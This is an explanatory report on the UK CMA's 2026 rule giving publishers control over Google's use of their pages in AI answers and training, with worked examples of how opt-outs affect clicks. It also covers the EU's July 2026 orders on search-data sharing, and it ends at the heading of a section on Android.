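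Publishers warned that Google could fall back on fine-tuning. They also said that fine-tuning had commercial value, and that they could bargain over it only if they were able to refuse it. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group also disputed the technical argument, saying that Google's generative and ranking systems were already distinct.

Google then conceded to the CMA that it could keep pages withheld through Google-Extended out of any further fine-tuning of the models it uses only to write AI answers. It later said it did not expect to have to build an additional control. These statements weakened its argument about cost, and the CMA added fine-tuning to the final rule.

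Google had also warned that the change could hurt publishers in ordinary search results, because models not trained on a page might estimate its relevance less accurately. The CMA thought Google could limit this effect, since it has a very large index and can pay for content. The CMA redacted part of its reasoning, so outsiders can't fully assess it.

The protection does not require Google to remove what its models have already learned. A newspaper that opts out in December 2026 can keep its articles out of later training but cannot undo earlier training.

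The other limit concerns which models the duty covers. The notice applies to "the models used to generate responses" in AI answers, but Google's assurance was about models it uses only for that purpose. If Google uses one model both to rank pages and to write answers, the notice appears to cover it but Google's assurance does not. Publishers can't see how Google classifies its models, so the CMA will have to check.

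### Directories and single pages

A directory is a section of a website, such as all the pages whose addresses begin with the newspaper's name followed by "/recipes/". Directory-level control lets a publisher withhold one section or, by choosing the top directory, the whole site, while page-level control lets it withhold a single article.

Google opposed page-level control over grounding. It said that withholding individual pages would not fix systematic errors in AI answers, and that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly to check for changes, which would burden both Google and publishers. It also thought searchers would find the results confusing and inconsistent.

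The CMA pointed out that Google already follows similar instructions on individual pages, such as the nosnippet tag, and said it had seen no evidence that the new control would require more crawling. It also argued that many sites have some pages they could withdraw without serious harm and others they could not. If these sites had to withdraw everything or nothing, fewer would use the control, and Google would have less reason to make AI answers worthwhile for publishers.

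Google eventually agreed that page-level control was feasible but said it needed nine months. In January the CMA had mentioned control over directories and pages only in its draft notes. It moved both into the notice, which made them binding and let it set a later date for pages. It did not require page-level control in Google-Extended, because rebuilding Google-Extended would be more onerous and publishers lose less by leaving the Gemini assistant than by leaving Search.

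The notice does not specify how quickly a control has to work. Delay was already a problem for news publishers that used Google's existing tags. In January the CMA asked whether Google should let publishers quickly block a single page from AI answers through Search Console, the service in which Google reports to site owners. A similar tool already removes pages from ordinary results temporarily. Several publishers wanted controls that acted fast and that their own software could operate. Google said that requiring this would be disproportionate, and the CMA required only that publishers be able to withhold pages "effectively and efficiently". A publisher that waited three weeks for an instruction to take effect would have a good argument that the control was not efficient.

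Google also worried that it might build its own page-level system just before the industry agreed on a different one. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is discussing how sites should signal their preferences about AI. If a standard emerges, the CMA will consider changing this part of the rule.

### Ranking, snippets and other ways to get the page

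The last paragraph of the notice forbids Google to penalise publishers for using the controls, for example by moving their pages down in ordinary results. Without this protection, the right to withhold pages would be of little use. The CMA also expects publishers who use the controls to keep their snippets, which is the main practical improvement on the nosnippet tag.

The ban on changing how a page looks is narrower than in the January draft. The draft would have barred Google from displaying pages differently according to whether a publisher had opted out, and its notes extended this to any change that could reduce clicks. The final notes cover adverse changes intended to treat withheld pages differently because of the opt-out. Publishers can measure a fall in clicks, but only Google has the records that would show why it made a change. The CMA also accepts that Google may not be able to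 prevent every indirect effect on ranking. A separate rule on fair ranking, which begins two weeks later, gives publishers some further protection.

Google can still try to persuade publishers to stay in its AI answers, either by promoting the benefits or by negotiating deals over whether they use the controls. The CMA will look at such deals as possible evidence that the rule has strengthened publishers' bargaining position.

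Google also may not get around an opt-out by obtaining the same pages elsewhere, for instance by knowingly paying another company to crawl a site that has withheld its content. The January wording did not include "knowingly".

The CMA makes an exception for open-source datasets, which are collections of web pages that anyone may download. It considers it reasonable for Google to use withheld pages found in such a dataset if its compilers obtained the content legally. Many publishers objected that the legality of these datasets is often disputed. DMG Media called the exception an "overseas dataset loophole" and wanted it limited to datasets whose compilers had complied with UK copyright law.

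The CMA kept the exception because the datasets are available to everyone. The rule is meant to stop Google from exploiting its power in search, and a dataset that any AI company can download gives Google no special advantage. Still, the exception leaves publishers with less control than they might expect. An old dataset is little help in answering a question about this week's hosepipe ban, but it may still be good training material, so the exception probably weakens the protection against training more than the protection against grounding.

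### UK searchers, publishers anywhere

The duties to provide controls, data and credit apply to AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. A newspaper in Ohio can keep its pages out of answers shown in the UK, but the rule gives no publisher, including British ones, the right to keep its pages out of answers shown in the US. The CMA thinks Google can reasonably rely on the location that a person's device reports.

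The January draft defined a publisher as anyone who made content available to people in the UK through Google's search services. Google objected that this could cover an American site's content in an answer shown to an American, because the same page is also available in the UK. The CMA rewrote the rule to exclude such cases but kept foreign publishers in it, because otherwise British sites that withdrew their pages could lose traffic to foreign competitors that had no right to withdraw theirs.

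A limit based on the searcher's location works well for grounding, which happens separately for each search. It fits training less well, because Google can use one model in many countries. Google-Extended already applies worldwide, and the CMA noted that if Google complied more broadly than required, it might not need to maintain different systems for the UK.

Google plans to offer the controls globally, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). That would help British publishers with many foreign readers, such as the *Guardian*, which earns 38% of its revenue overseas. However, the UK rule would not stop Google from later withdrawing the controls in other countries.

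The ban on penalties has no such geographical limit. The CMA added it in this form because publishers might fear that Google would push their pages down in other countries if they opted out in the UK.

### What Google must tell publishers

Google has to publish an explanation of how it uses publishers' pages for training and grounding, and of what each control does and does not cover. In its draft notes, the CMA also asked for a list of the products that each control affected. Google objected that the CMA could not ask for a definition that fitted any product and also demand a list. The CMA dropped the list, partly because Google would have had to update it after every minor change.

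Google also feared that it would have to reveal to competitors how its AI works. The CMA now allows it to leave out commercial information if disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate business interests. Google has to tell the CMA what it has omitted and why. It can't justify an omission merely by saying that the information might lead publishers to opt out, or that Google has never published it.

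Google must also give each publisher the number of impressions and clicks its pages receive in AI answers, and their click-through rate, which is clicks as a percentage of impressions. It must now report these figures separately from those for ordinary results.

Google does not have to give publishers separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Many publishers asked for them because people use the two features differently and may click less in one than in the other. Google said that people move between the features during a single search, so a click does not clearly belong to either, and that separate figures would be too volatile to be useful. The CMA redacted the cause of that volatility. It left its requirement unchanged, saying that combined figures were enough for publishers to decide whether to use the controls. Google's point about people moving between the features is fair, but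 it could provide separate figures and explain their limits, and publishers could ignore any they found too erratic.

The CMA also declined to require Google to disclose more about its crawling. Publishers had wanted to know how often Google crawled their pages and for what purpose, which would have helped them negotiate licences and check for copyright infringement.

Publishers did better on the issue of click quality. Google argued that they could already assess visitors by combining its reports with their own website statistics, and that requiring a new quality measure from Google alone would be unfair. The CMA agreed that Google should not have to produce one, but it requires Google to make visits from AI answers identifiable in publishers' own statistics, so that publishers can judge them by whatever standard they like.

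A publisher that can recognise these visitors can count how many buy something or subscribe. That would help test the part of Google's claim about "higher-quality clicks" that Agarwal and Sen's experiment did not cover.

### Crediting the source

Google must take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately in AI answers and to give searchers a clear way to reach the source. It may consider the searcher's experience, the look of the page and the need for a variety of sources. The duty covers only Search, so the Gemini assistant is exempt.

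The draft required "sufficient" attribution and, according to its notes, Google should provide a way to reach any page that had made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said it was inherently difficult to identify those pages, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources to be safe, which it predicted would reduce clicks for publishers. The CMA accepted that the phrase was ambiguous and the task technically hard, and removed the phrase.

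Many publishers had asked for a minimum standard for credits or a duty to make them prominent. The CMA replied that people can reasonably disagree about design and that detailed instructions might hold back innovation. It also removed a draft note asking Google to explain how it made sources prominent enough for searchers to notice, saying the rule itself now made this clear. But the rule does not mention prominence. A small link icon at the end of a paragraph might count as a clear means of reaching the source, even if few people click it.

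Google also won a concession on accuracy. In its draft notes, the CMA asked Google to publish measurements of how factual its AI answers were. Google said these would reveal sensitive information to competitors and help people manipulate its systems. The CMA dropped the request because nobody could compare the measurements with figures for other companies' AI, and because it had no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate. Google still has to explain how it checks accuracy and what it does about errors.

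Publishers have no right to a correction when an AI answer misrepresents their work. Several had asked for a complaints process, but the CMA thought it would be too onerous given the size of Google's index. Google has to explain how publishers can report inaccurate credits, and the CMA noted that publishers can withdraw the affected page. Withdrawing a page stops Google from using it again but does not correct what earlier searchers read.

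### Deadlines and checks

Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed it. The only exception is page-level control over grounding, which takes effect on 3 March 2027. Some press reports, including SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act* (2026), said Google had nine months to comply with the whole rule. The CMA's one-page August summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), confirms the December date for everything except page-level control.

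Publishers had argued that even six months was too long, because Google could build on controls it already had. Google began testing an opt-out in June, and by August, according to the CMA, it was introducing parts of the control and some of the new data. But as of 5 December, two days after the deadline, neither Google nor the CMA appears to have said publicly whether everything due was in place.

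Google's first compliance report is due on 3 January 2027, according to the CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* (2026). It must describe the position on the first day the rule applied and include data on how many publishers use each control and on how many pages. Google must also describe how it tested the controls, how it avoided obtaining withheld pages by other routes, and what complaints it received. A "nominated officer", whom Google appoints to oversee compliance, must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that the report is complete and accurate. The CMA expects to order Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version, but has not set a date.

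A second report is due in July 2027, and Google will then report once a year until the rule expires on 10 October 2030. As with the ranking rule, the CMA did without an initial independent audit. It decided it could rely on Google's implementation plan and reports at first, and commission an outside expert later if it had concerns. For the first few months, the CMA will therefore depend heavily on Google's own account of systems that nobody else can inspect.

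The CMA will also watch whether the rule helps publishers, not just whether Google obeys it. It plans to look at how many publishers use the controls, what happens to their traffic, and whether Google signs more deals with them. It will also monitor AI agents, which might change how Google uses publishers' pages.

### How a newspaper might use the controls

The newspaper from the earlier example might want to withhold its investigations from AI answers but leave its recipes in. An investigation takes months, and a summary could give away the main finding or get an accusation wrong. The web has thousands of lentil soup recipes, so if the newspaper withdrew its own, the AI answer would probably link to another site instead.

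Most of the investigations are in one directory, so since 3 December the newspaper should have been able to withhold them together. It can also use Google-Extended for that directory, to keep the articles out of further training and out of the Gemini assistant. A few are in the politics section among the daily news, and Google does not have to let the newspaper withhold those separately until March. Until then, the newspaper can move them, withhold the whole politics section, or use the nosnippet tag and lose their snippets.

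If a newspaper withholds an investigation from Google's AI answers, people in the UK who search for the subject should still see the newspaper's link and snippet in the ordinary results. An AI answer may still appear above them, based on other sites' reports of the findings, which the newspaper can't stop Google from using.

Suppose the newspaper then looks at the figures for its recipes. In the first month, they appear 80,000 times in AI Overviews, where 2% of appearances lead to a click, and 20,000 times in AI Mode, where 1% do. That makes 1,800 clicks from 100,000 impressions, and Google reports a combined click-through rate of 1.8%. In the second month, the recipes appear 50,000 times in each feature. The newspaper gets 1,500 clicks, and its combined rate falls to 1.5%. The rate in each feature hasn't changed, but Google doesn't have to provide separate figures, so an editor can't see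 this and might conclude that the recipes have become less appealing.

The figures also don't show how many of those readers would have come through the ordinary results anyway. From March the newspaper could find out with an experiment, withholding a random half of its recipes for a month. It could count the visits in its own website statistics, since Google has to make visits from AI answers identifiable. This helps because the CMA's notes require Google to break down its own figures by publisher, not by page. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

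| Visits in one month | Recipes left in AI answers | Recipes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| From links in AI answers | 900 | 0 |
| From ordinary results | 6,000 | 6,500 |
| Total | 6,900 | 6,500 |

In this case, appearing in AI answers brings the newspaper about 400 extra visits. The answers brought 900 visits in total, but about 500 of those readers would have found the ordinary link anyway. If the withheld recipes had received 7,200 visits, the newspaper would have done better to withhold all its recipes.

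The experiment would not measure how many visits the newspaper loses to AI answers overall, because Google would still answer most of the same searches using other sites' recipes. If a handful of popular recipes bring in most of the visits, one half could by chance contain more of them than the other, so the newspaper might have to run the experiment for several months and swap the halves partway through.

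## Whether an opt-out is enough: separate crawlers, payment and use so far

Google began testing its own opt-out on 3 June 2026, the day the CMA imposed the publisher rule. The control is easy to use, but publishers may gain very little from it. Many told the CMA that they would rather have separate crawlers, a duty on Google to ask permission first, or payment.

### The switch in Search Console

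The control is a Search Console setting that lets the owner of a registered site include it in Google's AI features or exclude it. Sites are included by default. If the owner excludes a site, Google stops using its pages to write AI Overviews, AI Mode answers and the AI features in Discover, and removes its links from them. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports, citing Google's instructions, that the change generally takes one or two days, though stored copies can remain longer. Search Engine Journal reports that Google said it would start acting on owners' choices on 17 June.

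A site that opts out of Google's AI answers gets no visits or impressions from them. Google promises not to use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. The opt-out doesn't cover training, which a site has to block separately with Google-Extended. Google may still use the site's text to help its systems understand the language of searches and pages.

PPC Land describes the switch as applying to a whole domain. But Google also lets an owner register part of a site in Search Console as a separate property, which inherits the main site's setting unless the owner changes it. If the setting works that way, a newspaper could register its recipes directory and exclude only that, which would give it the directory-level control that the CMA's rule now requires.

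A newspaper that opts out of AI answers may also lose more than it expects. Search Engine Journal reported that NewzDash, a company that tracks news results for publishers, found rows of Top Stories headlines inside AI Overviews on American results pages for trending news. A newspaper that opted out might lose its place in those rows too. If Google moves more of the ordinary results page inside the AI answer, newspapers that opt out will lose more, even though the switch stays the same.

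To help owners decide, Google launched new reports on the same day. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) says the reports show a site's impressions in AI features. Owners can break these down by page, country, device and date. At launch the reports did not include clicks, so an editor could see that a recipe had appeared 5,000 times in AI answers but not whether anyone had visited it. The CMA's rule now requires click figures too.

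The switch was available only to UK sites in late June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026). Google's planned worldwide release seems to have begun since then, because site owners in the US and other countries reported seeing the switch, according to the marketing agency Herdl's *Search Generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*.

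### Little sign of use

Neither Google nor the CMA appears to have published figures on how many sites have used the switch. The CMA should receive the first figures in Google's compliance report in January. In the two months after the launch, no large publisher seems to have announced that it was opting out of AI answers, and the rule doesn't seem to have led to any licensing deals. Google had made some content deals earlier, including one with Reddit in 2024.

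Many in the industry expected very few publishers to opt out, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*. Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, called the option "nonsensical" and doubted that anyone would use it.

Google-Extended is the nearest precedent for the new control. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), its January paper on the publisher rule, says that sites use Google-Extended less often than they block similar crawlers such as OpenAI's. A few publishers hadn't used it because they weren't sure what it did, which should be less of a problem now that Google has to explain its controls. A few publishers told the CMA that they expected to use the new control or rely on it in negotiations with Google. The CMA thinks the control could restrain Google even if publishers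 seldom use it. But the threat of opting out only puts pressure on Google if publishers could plausibly carry it out.

### Ten publishers and a thousand searches

Suppose people make 1,000 searches on a subject that ten equally good sites cover. Without an AI summary, the searches bring those sites 150 clicks. With a summary, the ordinary results get 80 clicks and the links in the summary get 10, so the total falls by 40%. That is close to the fall Agarwal and Sen measured in their experiment, but the other numbers are invented.

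| Situation | Clicks for one publisher | Clicks for each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are in the summary | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| The one publisher opts out alone | 8 | about 9.1 | 90 |
| All ten opt out and the summary disappears | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| The one publisher then returns as the only source | 18 | 8 | 90 |

A publisher that opts out alone keeps its 8 clicks from the ordinary results and loses its one click from the summary. Google writes the summary from the other nine sites, so readers still get their answer at the top of the page. If all ten opted out, each would get 15 clicks. But any one of them could then return, collect all 10 clicks from the summary's links, and get 18 in total. Each publisher gets more clicks by staying in, whatever the others do, so all ten stay in and get 9 each.

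Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won't Help* makes the same objection to the CMA's remedy. It argues that Google would still show AI Overviews after a publisher opted out, so the publisher would not get its traffic back, and its rivals would get the visits from the summary's links.

The result depends on a few assumptions, including that the links in the summary bring enough clicks to tempt a publisher back. If they brought only 6 clicks in total, a publisher returning alone would get 14, fewer than the 15 it gets when everyone stays out, so none would have a reason to return once all ten had left. The tipping point is 7 clicks, which is about what the links would bring here at the 8% share of clicks that Agarwal and Sen found for such links. A joint withdrawal might therefore hold in practice, if publishers could ever achieve one, but it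 would still make no sense for one of them to leave first.

The example also assumes that the ten publishers are the only possible sources. In practice, some source will nearly always let Google use its content. If every newspaper withheld its article about the hosepipe ban, Google could use the water company's announcement, and the water company wants people to know the date whether or not they visit its site.

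A publisher with exclusive material is in a stronger position to opt out, because Google may then have too little to write a summary from, and the publisher could get back many of the lost clicks. This advantage lasts only until other sites report the same facts.

The CMA relied on the first of these two situations when it considered how opt-outs would affect searchers. It thought opt-outs would do little harm to AI answers because Google's index is so large that Google could probably find a substitute for a withheld page. For the same reason, a typical publisher's withdrawal would not worry Google much. The CMA added that Google could make deals with "key publishers" whose content it needed to keep. Such deals would help publishers with distinctive material but would offer little to a gardening site that gives the same advice as many others.

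A publisher that opts out alone loses few visits in this example because most clicks still come from ordinary results. The CMA expects people to keep relying on those results for the foreseeable future, but says publishers could lose more by opting out if AI features become more central to search. Suppose the ordinary results brought only 40 clicks and the summary's links brought 30. Each publisher would then get 7 clicks by staying in and 4 by opting out, a loss of nearly half.

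### Could publishers leave together?

Publishers might try to agree to withhold their pages at the same time, but competition law makes that risky. The UK's Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, and such a pact among rival newspapers could look like a collective boycott. EU law and the US Sherman Act contain similar prohibitions.

UK and EU law exempt agreements if they bring enough benefits, consumers get a fair share of those benefits, the restrictions go no further than necessary, and competition remains. Publishers could argue that a joint withdrawal would help pay for journalism. They would have to prove this, and Google would reply that searchers had lost a useful feature. No court appears to have decided such a case, and the CMA's June decision does not address the question.

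A publisher may decide on its own to leave after seeing rivals do so, as long as they have not coordinated. Publishers can also license their work jointly through a rights body such as Germany's Corint Media, although competition law limits how such bodies operate. Australia's 2021 news bargaining code lets news businesses negotiate with platforms as a group. The CMA could reduce the uncertainty in the UK by saying what kinds of cooperation it would accept.

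### Separate crawlers

Many publishers would have preferred Google to run a separate crawler for AI. They could then have disallowed it in robots.txt, as they can already do with OpenAI's. In January the CMA considered a version with three crawlers, one for the search index, one for training and one for grounding.

Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites and helps them manage crawlers, supported separate crawlers, as did the BBC, DMG Media, Guardian Media Group and several news trade bodies. They argued that a publisher could check its own server records to see which crawler had visited and what it had taken, whereas with an opt-out switch it has to trust Google to respect its choice. Some also told the CMA that separate crawlers would work better with outside tools and marketplaces for selling access to content. The Association of Online Publishers noted that Microsoft and OpenAI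 already run separate crawlers. Academics from the SCiDA project thought the opt-out might prove unworkable and separate crawlers might be necessary, according to the University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google’s web search dominance could address a “fundamental asymmetry”*.

Google called separation an extreme structural remedy that would bring consumers no tangible benefit. It told the CMA that the direct cost would be more than £150 million a year, averaged over five years. This covered building and running a second crawler and index, and stopping its AI products from reading the first index. Google also expected to pay for retraining its models on pages from the new crawler alone, and to fall behind rival AI assistants while its engineers did the work. It put the cost to others, including website hosts, at hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but warned that all its estimates were only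 rough indications.

The CMA did its own rough checks. OpenAI's crawlers were operating at about 30% of Googlebot's scale in July 2025. If a separate Google crawler for AI added 30% to Google's crawling, websites and their hosts would pay at least £25 million to £50 million a year to send the extra data. Google's extra electricity might cost another £30 million to £45 million. These sums are well below Google's own estimates, but they were enough for the CMA to conclude that a separate crawler would be more expensive than better controls.

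Cloudflare disagreed about the load on websites, saying that sites blocking the AI crawler would receive fewer requests and sites admitting it would see little increase. Others asked why Google found a separate crawler so burdensome when it already ran several. The CMA replied that Google's other crawlers were far smaller than Googlebot, citing estimates that Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025 and the others together for less than 8%.

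In June the CMA concluded that better controls would be about as effective as separate crawlers. Even with separate crawlers, Google could pass pages from one system to another after collecting them, so the CMA would have to inspect Google's systems in either case. This is a good reason not to expect separation to end distrust of Google. But separate crawlers would have let publishers check one step for themselves. The CMA gave that little weight because it judged the extra data unnecessary for its aim.

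Some critics thought any remedy based on crawlers was too narrow. Movement for an Open Web argued that crawling was only one of five ways Google gathers publishers' content, so Google could get the same material through direct data connections.

Separate crawlers would not solve the ten publishers' problem either. A newspaper that blocked Google's AI crawler would still get 8 clicks instead of 9, because Google would write the summary from the other nine sites.

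### The CMA's estimate of costs and benefits

Before imposing the rule, the CMA had to be satisfied that the rule's disadvantages would not be disproportionate to its aim. In January it estimated that the rule would directly cost Google no more than £40 million a year, mostly for building the new control, with up to £3.5 million for information and attribution. It estimated the benefits at £32 million to £111 million a year.

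The smaller part of the benefit is the £6 million to £17 million a year in publishers' revenue described earlier. The rest, £26 million to £94 million, is the value that people in the UK get from web pages beyond what they pay for them. To estimate this, the CMA started from an academic estimate that online content is worth between £33 billion and £121 billion a year to UK users. It took 29% of that value, the share of online time that people spend outside the twelve largest platforms, adjusted it for inflation, and assumed that the rule would preserve 0.2% of the result.

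The CMA did not measure that 0.2%. On its figures, the benefits would cover a £40 million cost if the rule preserved about 0.25% of the value at the low end of the range, or 0.07% at the high end. The CMA averaged the benefits over four years but the costs over five. Spreading both over five years reduces the benefits to roughly £26 million to £89 million. The cost is still below the middle of that range, as the CMA noted, but above the bottom.

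Other parts of the calculation are cautious. The £40 million is an upper limit, and the benefits leave out a better-informed public and stronger competition among AI assistants. The academic estimate is based on internet use in 2011, when people spent less time online. The larger doubt is whether the control would preserve even 0.2% if few publishers use it. Most of the benefit would then have to come from Google giving publishers better links, fuller data or money to keep them in.

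### Asking first

DMG Media's proposed consent rule would have applied to each product separately, so a site that agreed to AI Overviews would not also have agreed to let Google use its pages in later products. Movement for an Open Web and the Music Publishers Association also supported an opt-in.

In the example, a consent rule would start all ten publishers outside the summary, with 15 clicks each. The first to agree would get 18, and the others would then do better by agreeing too, until all ten were back at 9. So for publishers that follow these things closely, a consent rule would change the starting point but perhaps not the result.

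A consent rule would make more difference to sites whose owners never open Search Console. Google is now allowed to use their pages in AI answers, and under a consent rule it could not do so without their agreement. Google would have much less material by default, which would give it more reason to persuade publishers or pay them. But the rule would also exclude sites whose owners would have wanted the links but never got round to agreeing.

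Google and the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group, both objected that the CMA would restrict Google more tightly than its AI rivals. DMG Media had asked that the controls at least be simple, prominent and easy to use if the CMA kept the opt-out. Google's switch is simple, but PPC Land points out that small sites without staff to follow Google's announcements may never learn that it exists.

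### Paying for pages

Payment could directly compensate publishers for the clicks they lose. In the example, the ten publishers lose 60 clicks per 1,000 searches with a summary. At the advertising rates that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assumed for Wikipedia, $9 to $31 per 1,000 page views, Google would have to pay the ten publishers a total of about $0.54 to $1.86 per 1,000 such searches. The sum would be higher for publishers that also lose subscribers.

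Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that an opt-out would be ineffective and proposed a mandatory licensing scheme. They pointed to press publishers' rights under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which they thought Google's bargaining power had undermined.

France was the first country to put the directive's press right into national law. In 2019 Google announced that it would show snippets from French publishers only if they allowed it for free, and many agreed because they depended on the traffic. In 2020 the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate, and in 2021 it fined the company €500 million for failing to do so in good faith. Google signed paid agreements with French publishers only after these two interventions. In 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking its commitments, partly because it had used publishers' articles to train its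 Bard chatbot without telling them.

Earlier national laws gave publishers less. In 2014 the German publisher Axel Springer stopped Google from showing snippets for four of its sites. It reported that their traffic from Google's search results fell by about 40%, and after two weeks it allowed the snippets again. Spain tried to prevent this by making payment compulsory even if a publisher wanted to waive it. Google closed Google News in Spain in December 2014 and did not reopen it until 2022, after the law had changed.

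Google could respond to a UK payment scheme in the same way, by withdrawing AI answers from the UK, although publishers who want their old traffic back might not mind. The scheme's designers would also have to decide whether to pay shops and hobby sites, and how to tell which pages shaped an answer. Google might pass some of the cost on to searchers, but the CMA expected searchers to gain more from better-funded content.

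DMG Media and Which? urged the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms for publishers. The CMA said in June that it would watch whether publishers were securing fair payment and "if needed" would bring forward measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value". It did not set a date or say what evidence would lead it to act. Figures on use of the switch will not be enough to decide whether measures are needed, because publishers who are happy with AI answers and those who feel trapped in them will both not use it.

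## The EU orders of July 2026 on search data and Android

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission gave Google two orders under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), both meant to help Google's competitors. One makes Google share records of what people search for and click on with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web. The other makes it open up functions of Android phones that it now largely keeps for its own assistant, Gemini. The orders will affect publishers only indirectly, since they may change which companies use publishers' pages to answer questions, and how well those companies do it.

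### What a specification decision is for

The duties behind the orders had applied since March 2024. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to give other search engines anonymised search data on fair terms. Article 6(7) requires it to let other companies' products work with Android as well as its own do. Neither article is detailed, and the Commission and Google talked for two years about what the data duty meant in practice.

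On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened specification proceedings on both duties, with six months to finish them. It published draft measures for comment in April. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the press release announcing the orders, such proceedings do not assess compliance with the DMA, so they cannot end in a fine. Google therefore pays no fine for the two years in which, by the Commission's account, its data offer attracted no meaningful uptake. The orders are still binding, and if Google disobeys them, the Commission can impose the usual DMA fines and penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily sales, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*.

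### Who gets the search data, and what is in it

Google opened a licensing programme on 6 March 2024, the day before the data duty took effect. Licensees got a file of about 30 billion rows each quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reviewed most of the Commission's reasoning, which runs to more than 300 pages, and found that the Commission had rejected Google's terms on nearly every point.

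| | Google's offer from March 2024 | The July 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Search engines, but not AI chatbots | Search engines, and chatbots that offer web search |
| Searcher's location | Country | Region |
| What people did | Clicks | Clicks, other actions on the results page, and results viewed |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |

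An AI chatbot qualifies if it offers web search and its owner passes the same tests as any search engine. The owner's search service must average at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. The owner must also have offered that service in the EU for two consecutive years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. A company founded in 2020 that added web search to its chatbot in 2025 would have to wait until 2027, because it is too old to count as a newcomer.

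Google can turn away companies under EU sanctions and companies controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk. The rest must pass an independent audit before they receive any data, another within six months, and one every year after that.

If a woman in Cork typed "can I wash my car hosepipe ban" into Google on her phone, the record that Google shares would include her query, its language and her type of device, according to *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's guide to the search-data order. It would also list the addresses of the results she saw and their positions on the page, and show which one she clicked. Her location would appear only as a region, probably the south-west of Ireland, and the time she spent on a result only as a range. The record would leave out her account, her other searches and the exact time of the search.

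Google must pass records on as quickly as its own systems receive them, as far as that is technically feasible, but not until at least a week after the search. The delay matters for news but hardly at all for subjects that change slowly. If a water company announces a ban on Monday, rival search engines cannot use Google's clicks to improve their rankings for it until the following Monday, when most people will already know the rules. Each recipient gets a continuing supply for up to five years, whereas the US judgment guarantees only two deliveries of search and click data.

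Recipients pay Google's extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital involved. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value. Google may add a margin in exceptional cases, such as when the recipient is as large as a gatekeeper, but never for small or medium-sized companies.

A recipient may use the data only to improve its search service. It can learn which pages to index, or which to fetch as sources for its chatbot's answers. It may not use the data to train a general-purpose AI model, to profile people for advertising, or to copy Google's results systematically.

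Google has begun to carry out the order. It published its application rules on 31 August. According to *Google publishes the rules for licensing its European search data* (Fernandez, 2026), Google planned to send out licence agreements from 17 September and open test samples from 16 November. It must start sharing the full data in January 2027.

### Rare searches and the privacy dispute

Under its old programme, Google protected privacy by releasing a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months.

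In a hypothetical set of 1,000 searches about hosepipe bans, 150 people type each of four common wordings, such as "hosepipe ban", for a total of 600 searches. The other 400 searches use 200 different wordings, each typed by two people. Google's rule would keep the four common wordings and remove the other 200.

| | Before the filter | After the filter | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct queries | 204 | 4 | 98% |
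| Searches | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |

The Commission found that Google's filter removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries. The share of searches lost can be much smaller, as in the invented example above, but those are the searches a small search engine most needs help with.

The new method checks the words in a query instead of counting how many people typed the whole query. Google first removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily tell which queries came from the same person. It then drops queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses. PPC Land reports that a word counts as rare if fewer than 50 people used it. The query "Can I fill a paddling pool from a water butt" should stay in the data even if only one person ever typed it, because all its words are common.

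Finally, Google must make records less specific or remove them until each searcher belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. The Commission says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. Someone searching in Finnish on a tablet in rural Portugal might be in a group of fewer than 1,000, in which case Google would have to give a wider location or leave the record out.

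Google says this is not enough. According to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data* (2026), its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said that Europeans' searches "would be exposed to unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymisation, knowledge or consent. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, said in an interview quoted by Schwartz that people ask a search engine things they would not ask a spouse or doctor, and that hackers could steal the queries once they left Google's data centres.

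The order excludes search histories, so Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, overstated its scope when he complained of having to share "people's private search history". Fox's worry about single queries is stronger, because a search for "caretaker job epilepsy" with the name of a village school could point to one person even though it contains only ordinary words.

The Commission responds that contracts and audits make the remaining risk insignificant. Recipients must keep the data in a closed environment, delete it after a set period, and not combine it with other data or try to identify anyone. But these contracts would not bind someone who stole the data. Only the technical steps would then protect searchers, so the dispute is about how well those steps work. Google and the Commission ran several rounds of tests, and the Commission can change the method if new tests reveal weaknesses.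 It will also review the measures every two years.

The method protects only the person who searches. If a fan looks up Kylian Mbappé, Google has to hide the fan's identity but not the footballer's name. The shared file therefore contains personal data about the people others search for, and recipients have to follow EU data protection law when handling it.

Fox also said the companies receiving the data would typically not be European. He may be right, since the order does not favour European firms. It requires recipients to process the data in the European Economic Area or give it equivalent protection elsewhere.

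### What rival assistants gain on Android

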